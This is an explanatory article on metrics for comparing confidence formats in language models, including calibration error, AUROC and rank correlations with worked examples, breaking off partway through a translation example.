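# Metrics for Agreement Between Confidence Formats in Language Models

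## Confidence formats and the kinds of agreement between them

A large language model writes its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Its confidence in an answer is an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. People and software use these estimates to decide which answers to accept, check or discard. Researchers can ask the model for a number or a word, let it decline to answer, inspect the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers match. Each of these is an elicitation format. Metrics for agreement between formats measure how closely two formats match in the confidence they indicate for the same answers.

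One reason to compare formats is to learn whether a stated confidence reflects anything stable. If a model reports 90 out of 100 for an answer and then, on a scale of words, picks "mostly guessing" for the same answer, a user has little reason to trust either reply. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) points out that researchers often treat the formats as interchangeable, and tests this assumption on five small models from the Qwen2.5 family.

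The other motive is to use stated confidence in place of sampling or token probabilities, since sampling takes a lot of compute and many providers hide token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, so that its stated confidence would reflect how much its sampled answers agree, but the pre-registered test came out negative.

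### One question in five formats

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" as a sample item from its multiple-choice test. The options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, and Sugeno counts as correct. The table shows invented examples of what each format might return if a model picks Sugeno.

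| Format | Reply | Possible values | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100 | 85 | 101 in principle, far fewer in practice | text output |
| One of five labels | FAIRLY_CONFIDENT | five, in order | text output |
| Answer or pass | answer | two | text output |
| Token probability | 0.62 | continuous | token probabilities |
| Agreement among ten samples | 7 of 10, or 0.7 | steps of 0.1 | text output, ten runs |

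When models state their confidence as a number, they use few of the available values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values across a whole sentiment-classification test, and that more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. Many questions therefore have the same confidence, and these ties matter a good deal for rank correlation. The five labels in the table come from Ghosh and colleagues, whose scale runs from CERTAIN through SOMEWHAT_UNSURE and MOSTLY_GUESSING down to NO_IDEA. Labels have an order but no numeric values, so comparing them with numbers requires mapping each label to a probability. Papers usually call both formats "verbalized confidence".

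Answer-or-pass returns a decision. Ghosh and colleagues told the models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass earns 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 2/3. A model that maximises points would thus reveal only whether its confidence exceeds 2/3. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a general form of the same scheme. They tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target $t$, and set the penalty for a mistake at $t/(1-t)$ points, so a target of 2/3 gives the penalty of 2.

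A model's actual decision to commit to an answer or abstain depends on both its confidence and how readily it abstains in general. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer first and then choose whether to commit to the answer or abstain, with no points at stake. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of questions when the prompt included a warning to be cautious and on 35% without it. Abstention under one prompt wording is therefore weak evidence about the model's confidence.

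Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to tokens when it produced the answer. In a multiple-choice test, it can be the probability of the chosen option's digit. For free-text answers of several tokens, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers do not score lower just because they are long. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. To measure sampling agreement, which does not require token probabilities, the researcher runs the question repeatedly with some randomness in the choice of tokens, groups answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share in the relevant group. The result moves in steps of 0.1 with ten samples and 0.25 with four, the number used in Merdjanovska and colleagues' experiments.

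Which formats are available often depends on the user's access to the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts confidence methods by whether they need only the model's text, its token probabilities, or its hidden states. Four of the five formats here need only text. Access to token probabilities depends on the provider and the model. Kumaran could read them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, but not for the reasoning models Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B on the services he used. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error developers can expect from GPT-5 series models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Where token probabilities are available, reading them takes almost no extra resources. Merdjanovska and colleagues report that asking for a stated number takes 1.7 times the resources of the bare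 answer, and drawing four samples takes 4 times.

### Notation, calibration, ECE and AUROC

Let $i$ index the questions from 1 to $n$. For question $i$, two formats give the confidences $a_i$ and $b_i$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so a stated 85 becomes 0.85. The correctness label $y_i$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The values $a_i$, $b_i$ and $y_i$ must all refer to the same answer.

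A format is calibrated if its values match the share of right answers: of the answers at 0.9, nine in ten are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\,\bigr|$$

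Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, $\text{acc}_k$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_k$ is their mean confidence. A lower ECE is better. If a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence and three are right, its accuracy is 0.6 and the gap is 0.3. If these are its only answers, ECE is also 0.3. If it also gives five answers at 0.5 confidence and two are right, the gap in that bin is 0.1 and ECE falls to $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.2$.

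A low ECE does not make a format informative. Five of those ten answers are right, so a format that returned 0.5 for every one of them would have an ECE of zero and would give a user no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures exactly that ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two right answers have confidences 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. There are four pairs of one right and one wrong answer:

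- 0.9 against 0.7: the right answer is higher
- 0.9 against 0.3: the right answer is higher
- 0.6 against 0.7: the wrong answer is higher
- 0.6 against 0.3: the right answer is higher

The correct answer has higher confidence than the incorrect one in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. The constant format ties every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Halving all four confidences would change ECE but not AUROC, which depends only on their order.

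### Four claims in one word

Two confidence formats can agree in four senses. They can rank the questions in the same order, so that $b_i > b_j$ whenever $a_i > a_j$. They can give the same values, or at least values for which $|a_i - b_i|$ is small on most questions. They can relate to accuracy in the same way, with similar calibration and AUROC. And they can lead to the same decisions, with $a_i$ and $b_i$ on the same side of the threshold between answering and passing.

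In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the first three of these separately for 30 models and warned against reading one as another. Correlation can be high while the stated values are far too large. Values can be close only because both formats fall in the same narrow range. The table uses just four questions to show how much the claims can differ. Format $a$ has the confidences from the AUROC example, and two different formats serve as $b$.

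| Question | $y_i$ | $a_i$ | $b_i$, case 1 | $b_i$, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In case 1, both formats rank the questions in the same order and have the same AUROC, 0.75. Their values differ by 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, or 0.3 on average. With a threshold of 2/3, the model answers questions 1 and 2 under format $a$ but passes on all four under format $b$.

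Case 2 swaps the confidences of the two right answers with each other, and likewise those of the two wrong answers. Any metric computed from one format and the correctness labels, such as ECE or AUROC, therefore gives the same result for $a$ and $b$. Yet the formats order only two of the six pairs of questions the same way (1 above 2, and 3 above 4). At a threshold of 2/3 they disagree on every question, since the model would answer questions 1 and 2 under $a$ but questions 3 and 4 under $b$.

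A milder version of case 2 occurs in real data. For GPT-4o on 2,000 factual questions, Kumaran reports an AUROC of 0.606 for the stated number and 0.587 for a choice among ten labels, so the two formats were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the rank correlation between them was only 0.51 on a scale from -1 to 1, so they were not the same signal.

The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the confidences are used. Someone who sends the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer only needs the formats to rank answers in the same order. Someone who multiplies a confidence by the loss from an error needs the values themselves to agree. With a fixed threshold, only the resulting decisions need to agree, but small shifts in confidence near the threshold can change them. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*,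 Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used equivalent prompts to ask two models again for their confidence in the same fixed answers. The scores moved by only 0.043 to 0.084 on average, but 4% to 9% of decisions flipped at a threshold of 0.8. These percentages are rough because the study used only 100 questions.

### What can be measured without correctness labels

Comparing two formats by order, values or decisions requires only $a_i$ and $b_i$, so anyone who can run the model can do it. Comparing their relation to accuracy also requires $y_i$, so somebody has to grade the answers.

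Much of what people ask language models can't be marked right or wrong, because a recommendation or a forecast may have no right answer on record, or none yet. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) correlates models' stated confidence in such cases with a separate rating of how well supported each recommendation is, which requires no right answers. Even where an answer key exists, the correctness labels depend on how strictly it is applied. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient text-matching rule with exact matching, measured accuracy for the same answers fell from 0.493 to 0.387 on average. That change alone shifts ECE but doesn't affect the rank correlation between two confidence formats.

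Decisions offer an especially direct check, because a stated confidence and a known penalty together imply what the model should do, and checking whether it does so doesn't require knowing which answers are right. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the share of questions on which the model acts accordingly "policy consistency". On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, with penalties of 10 points or more for a mistake, that share ranged from 12% to 62% across ten models, mostly because the models answered when their stated confidence implied they should pass. Ghosh and colleagues found that their much smaller models did the opposite, passing when they should have answered. Of 15,000 stated numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher. At a confidence of 0.9 and a penalty of 2, answering is worth $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ points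 on average and passing is worth nothing, but the models passed on 26.8% of those questions.

AUROC can also be computed with a decision in place of the correctness label $y_i$. Kumaran also computes this version, as the probability that an answer the model later committed to had higher confidence than one it withheld. It measures agreement between a graded format and a yes-or-no format rather than accuracy.

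Correctness labels can go unnoticed in a comparison meant to exclude them. Ghosh and colleagues at first set the value of each confidence word to the share of answers with that word that were correct. They recognised that this was circular and switched to a fixed mapping. Kumaran rescales token probabilities to fit accuracy on a separate set of questions, so comparing those values with stated numbers already uses information from graded answers.

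A metric that leaves out correctness labels can show high agreement between two formats even when the answer is wrong. Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three further samples. All three samples matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A high stated confidence on such a question would match the sampling agreement.

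## Keeping the answer and the questions the same

Kim and Kang's "alignment rule" requires both confidences and the correctness label to refer to the same answer to the same question. The rule is easy to break because asking for confidence in a new format usually requires a new prompt, which can change the model's answer.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia. When asked for the answer alone, it replies "Sydney", with a token confidence of 0.55. When asked for an answer and a percentage, it replies "Canberra, 95%". The confidences differ by 0.40, but they are for different answers, so the gap doesn't show that the two formats conflict. The model might well have stated about 55% if asked about Sydney. The correctness labels also differ (0 for Sydney, 1 for Canberra). Grading only the first reply and using its label for both confidences would record the stated 95% as a confident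 error, although Canberra is correct.

A few questions on which the model's answer changes between formats can account for most of the average difference in confidence. Suppose a model gives the same answer in both formats on seven of ten questions, with confidences 0.05 apart, and different answers on the other three, with confidences 0.40 apart. The mean difference is $(7 \times 0.05 + 3 \times 0.40)/10 = 0.155$, about three times the 0.05 on the questions where the answer stayed the same.

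When separate prompts are used to get two formats of confidence, a model can choose different answers on about three in ten questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models on AfriMMLU, a set of four-option exam questions that professional translators put into 16 African languages. One prompt asked for only the letter of an option, and the probability of that letter served as token confidence. A separate prompt asked for a letter and a percentage. In the African languages, the models chose the same option under both prompts on 73% of questions, ranging from 44.6% to 90.0% across models. In English, they did so on about 90%.

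Accuracy was similar under both prompts even though individual answers changed. On the African-language questions where both replies were usable, the models were right 35.7% of the time under the first prompt and 36.5% under the second. Zhang and colleagues found that average accuracy did not change when they removed the request for confidence, but individual answers may also have changed in their study.

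Grimbly compared each type of confidence with the accuracy of its own answers, so each ECE is valid by itself. In the African languages, ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence, while in English it was 0.231 for both. The difference of 0.132 in the African languages could reflect how the models report confidence or which answers they give. It was still 0.105 on questions where both prompts led to the same option, so changed answers probably account for only a small part. On AfriXNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same restriction changed the difference from +0.009 to -0.021.

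Keeping only the questions with matching answers is an imperfect workaround. A model is more likely to repeat its answer on questions it finds easy, so the restriction also shifts the mix toward easier questions. Grimbly suggests fixing the answer first and then asking for confidence.

### Fixing the answer first

Kumaran used this design, first having the model answer the question and then asking, in separate requests, for a confidence label and a number from 0 to 100 for that answer. Changed answers therefore can't explain why the rank correlation between GPT-4o's labels and numbers was only 0.51. The disagreement comes from the difference between the formats, plus the noise that any rewording adds.

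Even when the answer is fixed, a model's confidence in it can depend on whether the answer appears to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same multiple-choice option either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. Chat models were more confident when the option appeared as their own answer. A fair comparison of two confidence formats should therefore put the answer in the same place for both.

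The condition can also fail in the grading code. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, describe such an error in their own software. For multiple-choice questions, one rule searched the whole reply for the letter the model had chosen, and the confidence referred to that letter. Another rule marked a reply correct only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. The two rules agree on a reply such as "C", but not on one that reasons first and mentions C in the middle of its last sentence. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, a science test, the five models' accuracy was between 0.098 and 0.198 under the second rule, but between 0.472 and 0.712 under the first rule for the same replies. Many replies were therefore marked wrong even though the letter the confidence referred to was right.

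### One answer in three contexts

The probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them, so token confidence can vary even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang measured this effect in five open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B), which answered short questions from four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU. Each of the 20 settings pairs one model with one dataset and has 734 to 1,155 questions.

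The original prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label, and changed only the text before the guess. They fed the model this text followed by the guess and read the probability it assigned to each token of the guess, without having it write anything new. The table gives averages over the 20 settings. The models had originally produced their guesses in the third context.

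| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | Token ECE | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message: question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| User's message: question alone; reply opens with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| User's message: request for guess and probability; reply opens with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence doesn't change, so it has an ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702 in every row. It is better than token confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones in the first context, by $0.702 - 0.568 = 0.134$ in AUROC, but worse in the third, by 0.055.

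In the first context, the absolute difference in AUROC between stated and token confidence within a setting averages 0.145. Moving to the third context shifts the difference by 0.189. For ECE, the difference is 0.304 and the shift is 0.287. The choice of context thus matters about as much as the choice between stated and token confidence. Under each metric, the better format changes in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes that the 95% intervals support.

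The nearly equal first and last values in the ECE column don't contradict this, because ECE rises in some settings and falls in others, and the changes cancel in the average. Token confidence is mostly too low in the first context and always too high in the third, so which context gives the lower ECE depends on the model's accuracy. Mean confidence is 0.149 in the first context and 0.732 in the third. If a model is right on 70% of questions, these values differ from its accuracy by 0.551 and 0.032. If it is right on 30%, they differ by 0.151 and 0.432. Consistent with this, the third context had the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above 0.5 and in none of those below.

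AUROC rose in all 20 settings. It depends only on how answers are ranked, so a change of scale cannot explain the rise. Some right answers must now tie with or outrank wrong answers that used to rank above them. The order of stated confidence is fixed while the order of token confidence changes, so the rank correlation between the two can also depend on the context, although Kim and Kang did not calculate it.

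Most of the change came from the instruction to keep the answer short. Adding an instruction to give a brief guess and nothing else moved the average AUROC difference from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of token confidence. The full prompt, which asks for a probability, moved it only slightly further, to 0.055 in favour of token confidence. So two prompts that don't mention confidence can lead to opposite conclusions about which format is better.

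Answers also get higher token confidence in the prompt that produced them. Kim and Kang had the models answer again under the short-guess instruction, and the new answer was a different string on 59.5% of questions, though some may differ only in wording. In the third context, the original guesses had a token confidence 0.187 higher than the new answers. In the first context, where the models had produced neither answer, the gap was 0.008.

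The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when the models saw the options and answered with a letter. AUROC then shifted by 0.043 on average, and which format did better by that metric never changed. Comparisons based on option letters are therefore less prone to this problem, though their first prompt already asked for the letter alone.

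### Grading rules, ECE estimators and supplied answers

Switching from lenient to exact matching lowered accuracy by 0.106, which changed the comparison between formats more in some contexts than in others. In the first context, token confidence is usually below accuracy and stated confidence is usually above it, so the drop moves accuracy closer to token confidence and further from stated confidence. If each format's ECE changed by the full 0.106, the gap between them would change by 0.212. The measured change was 0.181. In the third context, both formats' confidence is above accuracy, so both ECEs rise by about the same amount and the gap changes by only 0.005.

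The method of calculating ECE made little difference. Three estimators without fixed bins changed the gap by at most 0.027 on average, and the number of flips stayed at 8 for every bin count from 5 to 50. Using only the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean changed the ECE gap by 0.054.

A researcher can also hold the answer fixed by writing it into the model's reply and letting the model add only the probability. When Kim and Kang did this with the model's own guess, the mean stated confidence changed by no more than 0.022 in any setting, so the procedure itself has little effect on the mean. The exact wording of the answer matters more. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the main reference form received 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, though both were correct. If "United States of America" is rated in one format and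 "USA" in the other, some of the difference in confidence may come from the wording.

Models also stated barely more confidence in right answers than in plausible wrong ones. They gave the reference answer 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and gave the two identical confidence in 46% of pairs. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave that answer about as much confidence as the reference answer and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer. High confidence in a supplied answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

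Replacing the model's answer with the reference breaks the same-answer condition and can make token confidence look better. In the third context, the reference answer's token probability had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.757 for the model's own answer. This is expected because the reference tends to be probable when the model answers correctly and improbable when it doesn't. But the calculation needs the answer key, so it doesn't measure what a user could learn from the model's own confidence.

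### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang looked at twelve published studies that compare stated confidence with a probability or with sampling agreement. The studies use fifteen methods between them, and only eleven of the methods come with a full account of the context. Their checklist asks authors to report:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer
- that token confidence and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer
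- the full text before the answer when they read its token probabilities, including the chat formatting, and where the answer starts
- how they combined the token probabilities
- the correctness rule and the answer format
- a ranking metric such as AUROC beside ECE
- the ECE estimator and its bins
- intervals for the gap, calculated from the same resampled answers for both formats
- the source and exact wording of any answer they supplied

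No context is neutral, so the choice of context should depend on how the confidence score will be used. If software will decide whether to show a model's answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probabilities in the prompt that produced the answer. Thresholds and rescaling rules are also specific to one context. In all 20 settings, a rule fitted in the first context to turn token confidence into probabilities did worse in the third context than a rule fitted in the third, and vice versa.

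These effects may differ in size in other uses. The study used English questions with short answers and included no closed models, and most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models did not reason before answering, and Kim and Kang graded the answers by string matching.

### Missing and unparseable replies

A stated confidence is usable only if software can extract it from the reply, and how often this works can vary greatly with the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked Mistral-7B for its confidence after it had judged the sentiment of film reviews. They found a readable number in 98.8% of replies under one wording of the task and 0.2% (one reply in 500) under another, although the request for confidence was identical. They exclude from their averages any combination of model, dataset and prompt with a rate below 80%, and recommend reporting the rate for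 each combination because an average over prompts would hide such low rates.

Replies without a usable confidence score are rarely a random sample. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) could use only 574 of 1,368 replies, or 42%. The rest were cut off, refused to answer, ignored the requested format or gave their confidence in words such as "moderately confident". If models leave out the number mainly when they are unsure, the remaining replies overstate the models' average confidence.

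The rest were cut off, refused to answer, ignored the requested format or gave their confidence in words such as "moderately confident". If models leave out the number mainly when they are unsure, averaging only the replies that include one overstates the models' confidence.

Whether a reply includes a confidence number can depend strongly on whether the answer is right, as figures in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) show. They compared stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. For Qwen3-14B, the probe scored every reply, but only 72.3% to 98.0% of replies had a stated number, depending on the dataset. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions, 90.3% of replies had a stated number, and 26.7% of all replies were right. For the replies with a number, Xi and colleagues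 report $p(1-p) = 0.207$, where $p$ is the share that are right, which gives $p \approx 0.293$. Replies that had a number and were right therefore make up $0.903 \times 0.293 \approx 0.265$ of all replies. Right answers without a number make up only the remaining 0.002 or so, which means that only a few percent of the replies without a number were right.

Such gaps can reverse a result. In Grimbly's African-language data, about 9% of replies to the prompt asking for a percentage were unusable. With those replies counted as wrong, the models' accuracy was 33.4% under that prompt and 35.4% under the letter-only prompt. On questions where both replies were usable, the models were slightly more accurate under the percentage prompt.

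A metric that compares two formats naturally starts with the questions that have scores in both. With several formats or models, it starts with the questions they all share. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, keeps only questions that every model answered. This makes the comparison fair, but the result holds only for those questions, which may be easier than the rest. When a question is excluded because one format has no score, reporting the other format's average confidence on such questions would help readers judge how different they are.

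Filling the gaps with zeros is riskier. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does this for up to 5.9% of questions in one case. If the other format averages 0.8 on those questions, the zeros add $0.059 \times 0.8 \approx 0.047$ to the mean difference between the formats. They also tie these questions at the bottom of the ranking.

It is safer to use invented values to test how much the missing replies could matter. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' yes-or-no judgments, 5,965 of 84,088 replies were unreadable, and their share differed between experimental conditions. *AMEL* recalculated its main result with every missing reply set to the least favourable answer, and again with every one set to the most favourable. The same can be done for confidence. Suppose 90 of 100 questions have both scores, with a mean difference of 0.10, and the other ten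 have only a token confidence of 0.6. Each missing stated confidence could be anywhere from 0.6, a difference of 0, to 0, a difference of 0.6. The mean difference over all 100 questions is then between $(90 \times 0.10 + 10 \times 0)/100 = 0.09$ and $(90 \times 0.10 + 10 \times 0.6)/100 = 0.15$.

### Different questions, different results

Even with complete data, a metric's value depends on which questions are included. On AfriMMLU, Grimbly found an AUROC for token confidence of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The questions were translations of each other, but the models answered about half as many correctly in the African languages. Grimbly then dropped the easiest English questions until English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. The difference in AUROC nearly disappeared, because token confidence ranks answers poorly on hard English questions too.

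A comparison within groups of questions that were equally difficult in English gave a different result, with 0.191 of the original difference of 0.216 remaining. But the models still did worse in the African languages in almost every group, so the remaining difference may come from weaker confidence signals or from the questions being harder in those languages. In either case, a model that skipped uncertain questions to keep its error rate at the English level could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions.

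## Rank correlation between two formats

When two formats are applied to the same answers to the same questions, the least demanding test of agreement is whether they rank the questions in the same order. A rank correlation measures this with one number, which is 1 if the orders are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they show no overall tendency either way. Charles Spearman published one such coefficient in 1904, and Maurice Kendall published another in 1938. Studies of model confidence usually report Spearman's.

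### Computing both coefficients

The table gives invented confidences for six questions. The lowest confidence in each column has rank 1, and $d$ is the difference between a question's two ranks.

| Question | Token confidence $a$ | Stated confidence $b$ | Rank of $a$ | Rank of $b$ | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 5 | 6 | -1 | 1 |
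| 3 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 2 | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's coefficient, written $\rho$, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks. If $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the ranks of question $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\bar s$ their means, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2 \; \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

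Both means are 3.5. The sum on top is 15.5, and each sum under the root is 17.5, so $\rho = 15.5/17.5 = 0.89$. When no two questions share a value, a shortcut gives the same result:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} = 0.89$$

Kendall's coefficient, $\tau$, compares how the two formats order each pair of questions. Six questions make 15 pairs. The formats disagree about the order of questions 1 and 2 and of questions 4 and 5, and they agree on the other 13 pairs. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, $(13 - 2)/15 = 0.73$. It equals the probability that the formats order a randomly chosen pair the same way minus the probability that they order it in opposite ways.

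The two coefficients are on different scales, so a $\tau$ of 0.73 in one study doesn't indicate lower agreement than a $\rho$ of 0.89 in another. The same number of reversed pairs can also affect them differently. Suppose token confidence gives questions 1 to 6 the ranks 6 to 1, with 6 the highest, and stated confidence gives the same order except that question 1 drops from the top to the bottom. Five pairs reverse, so $\tau = (10-5)/15 = 0.33$, while $\rho$ falls to 0.14. If the stated ranks are instead 4, 5, 6, 2, 1 and 3, five pairs also reverse and $\tau$ is again 0.33, but no question moves by more than two places and $\rho$ is 0.60. Spearman's $\rho$ squares the rank differences, so one question far out of place lowers it more than several small swaps.

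### What a rank correlation ignores

Like AUROC, both coefficients depend only on order, so any rescaling that keeps the order of the questions leaves them unchanged. In the earlier four-question example, both equal 1 in case 1, while in case 2 $\rho = -0.6$ and $\tau = -0.33$.

Rank correlation is useful for confidence words because it ignores scale. A researcher who correlates five ordered labels with a number from 0 to 100 has to rank CERTAIN above FAIRLY_CONFIDENT, but doesn't have to decide whether CERTAIN means 0.95 or 0.99. Every mapping that keeps the labels in order gives the same correlation.

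As in case 1, a high correlation can hide large differences in value. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from comparing one format across languages. They trained a hidden-state probe to estimate whether a statement is true, then applied it to the same statements in English, French and Polish. In the models with 40 billion parameters or more, the scores correlated above 0.7 for every pair of languages, and between 0.87 and 0.92 for the two Falcon 40B models. But a Friedman test, which checks whether matched scores differ systematically between groups, found significant differences between languages in every model, which the correlations alone would not have revealed. The test used enough statements (thousands) to detect small shifts, so it doesn't show that the differences were large.

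Rank correlation treats every step between neighbouring ranks as equal. Two answers with token confidences of 0.9999 and 0.9998 are one rank apart, and so are two answers at 0.9 and 0.5 if no other answer falls between them. When a model is nearly certain of most answers, much of the ranking may depend on differences too small to matter. Rounding token confidences to two decimals removes these differences but creates ties.

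### Average ranks and Kendall's tau-b

Stated confidences usually include ties. If the model in the table states 95 for questions 1 to 4, 90 for question 5 and 80 for question 6, the four 95s take up ranks 3 to 6, counting from the lowest confidence. Giving each of them the average rank, 4.5, avoids imposing an order that the model's replies don't contain.

| Question | Rank of $a$ | Stated confidence | Average rank |
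|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 95 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 95 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 95 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 95 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 90 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 80 | 1 |

The definition of $\rho$ as a correlation between ranks still applies. The sum of squares for the stated ranks is now 12.5 instead of 17.5, the numerator is also 12.5, and $\rho = 12.5/\sqrt{17.5 \times 12.5} = 0.85$. The coefficient is below 1 even though the two formats don't put any pair of questions in opposite orders.

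Kendall's coefficient needs a similar adjustment. Of the 15 pairs, stated confidence ties six, and the formats agree on the other nine. Dividing by all 15 gives 0.60. The version called tau-b takes the ties out of the denominator:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_a)(N - T_b)}}$$

Here $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs that the two formats put in the same order and in opposite orders, $N$ is the total number of pairs, and $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each format. In the example, $\tau_b = 9/\sqrt{15 \times 9} = 0.77$, which is still below 1 because only one of the formats has ties.

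A third coefficient, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, drops every tied pair and computes $(C-D)/(C+D)$. It equals 1 here, but it can depend on very few pairs. If a model states 95 for 99 questions and 90 for one, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs count, and all of them involve the question rated 90.

### Why the shortcut formula fails

The shortcut with squared rank differences requires both columns of ranks to have the full spread, 17.5 in the example. Ties shrink the spread, so the formula tends to overstate agreement. In the extreme case, a model states 95 for all six questions. Each question gets the average rank 3.5, the squared differences from the ranks of $a$ add up to 17.5, and the shortcut gives $1 - 6 \times 17.5/210 = 0.5$. The result is 0.5 for any number of questions and any token confidences. The proper coefficient is undefined here because the denominator is zero and a constant format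 has no order to compare.

The size of the error follows from the two formulas. Let $a$ have no ties, and let $c^2$ be the sum of squares for the ranks of $b$ divided by the sum it would have without ties. Expanding the squared differences gives

$$\text{shortcut} = \frac{1 - c^2}{2} + c\,\rho$$

If 95% of stated confidences are the same number, $c$ is about 0.38, and the computed coefficient for two uncorrelated formats is about 0.43.

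*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) and *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) both give the shortcut as their formula, although their data contain many ties. The software may have used a different formula, and an example in the second paper, a translation study, makes it possible to check. A model translated a sentence about ploughing fields into Russian with a verb that means "irrigated". The table shows the seven tokens of the translation, with 1 for a token the model later marked as fine and 0 for one it marked as doubtful.

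| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.086 | 0.876 | 0.797 | 0.174 | 0.930 | 0.914 | 0.894 |
| Rank | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
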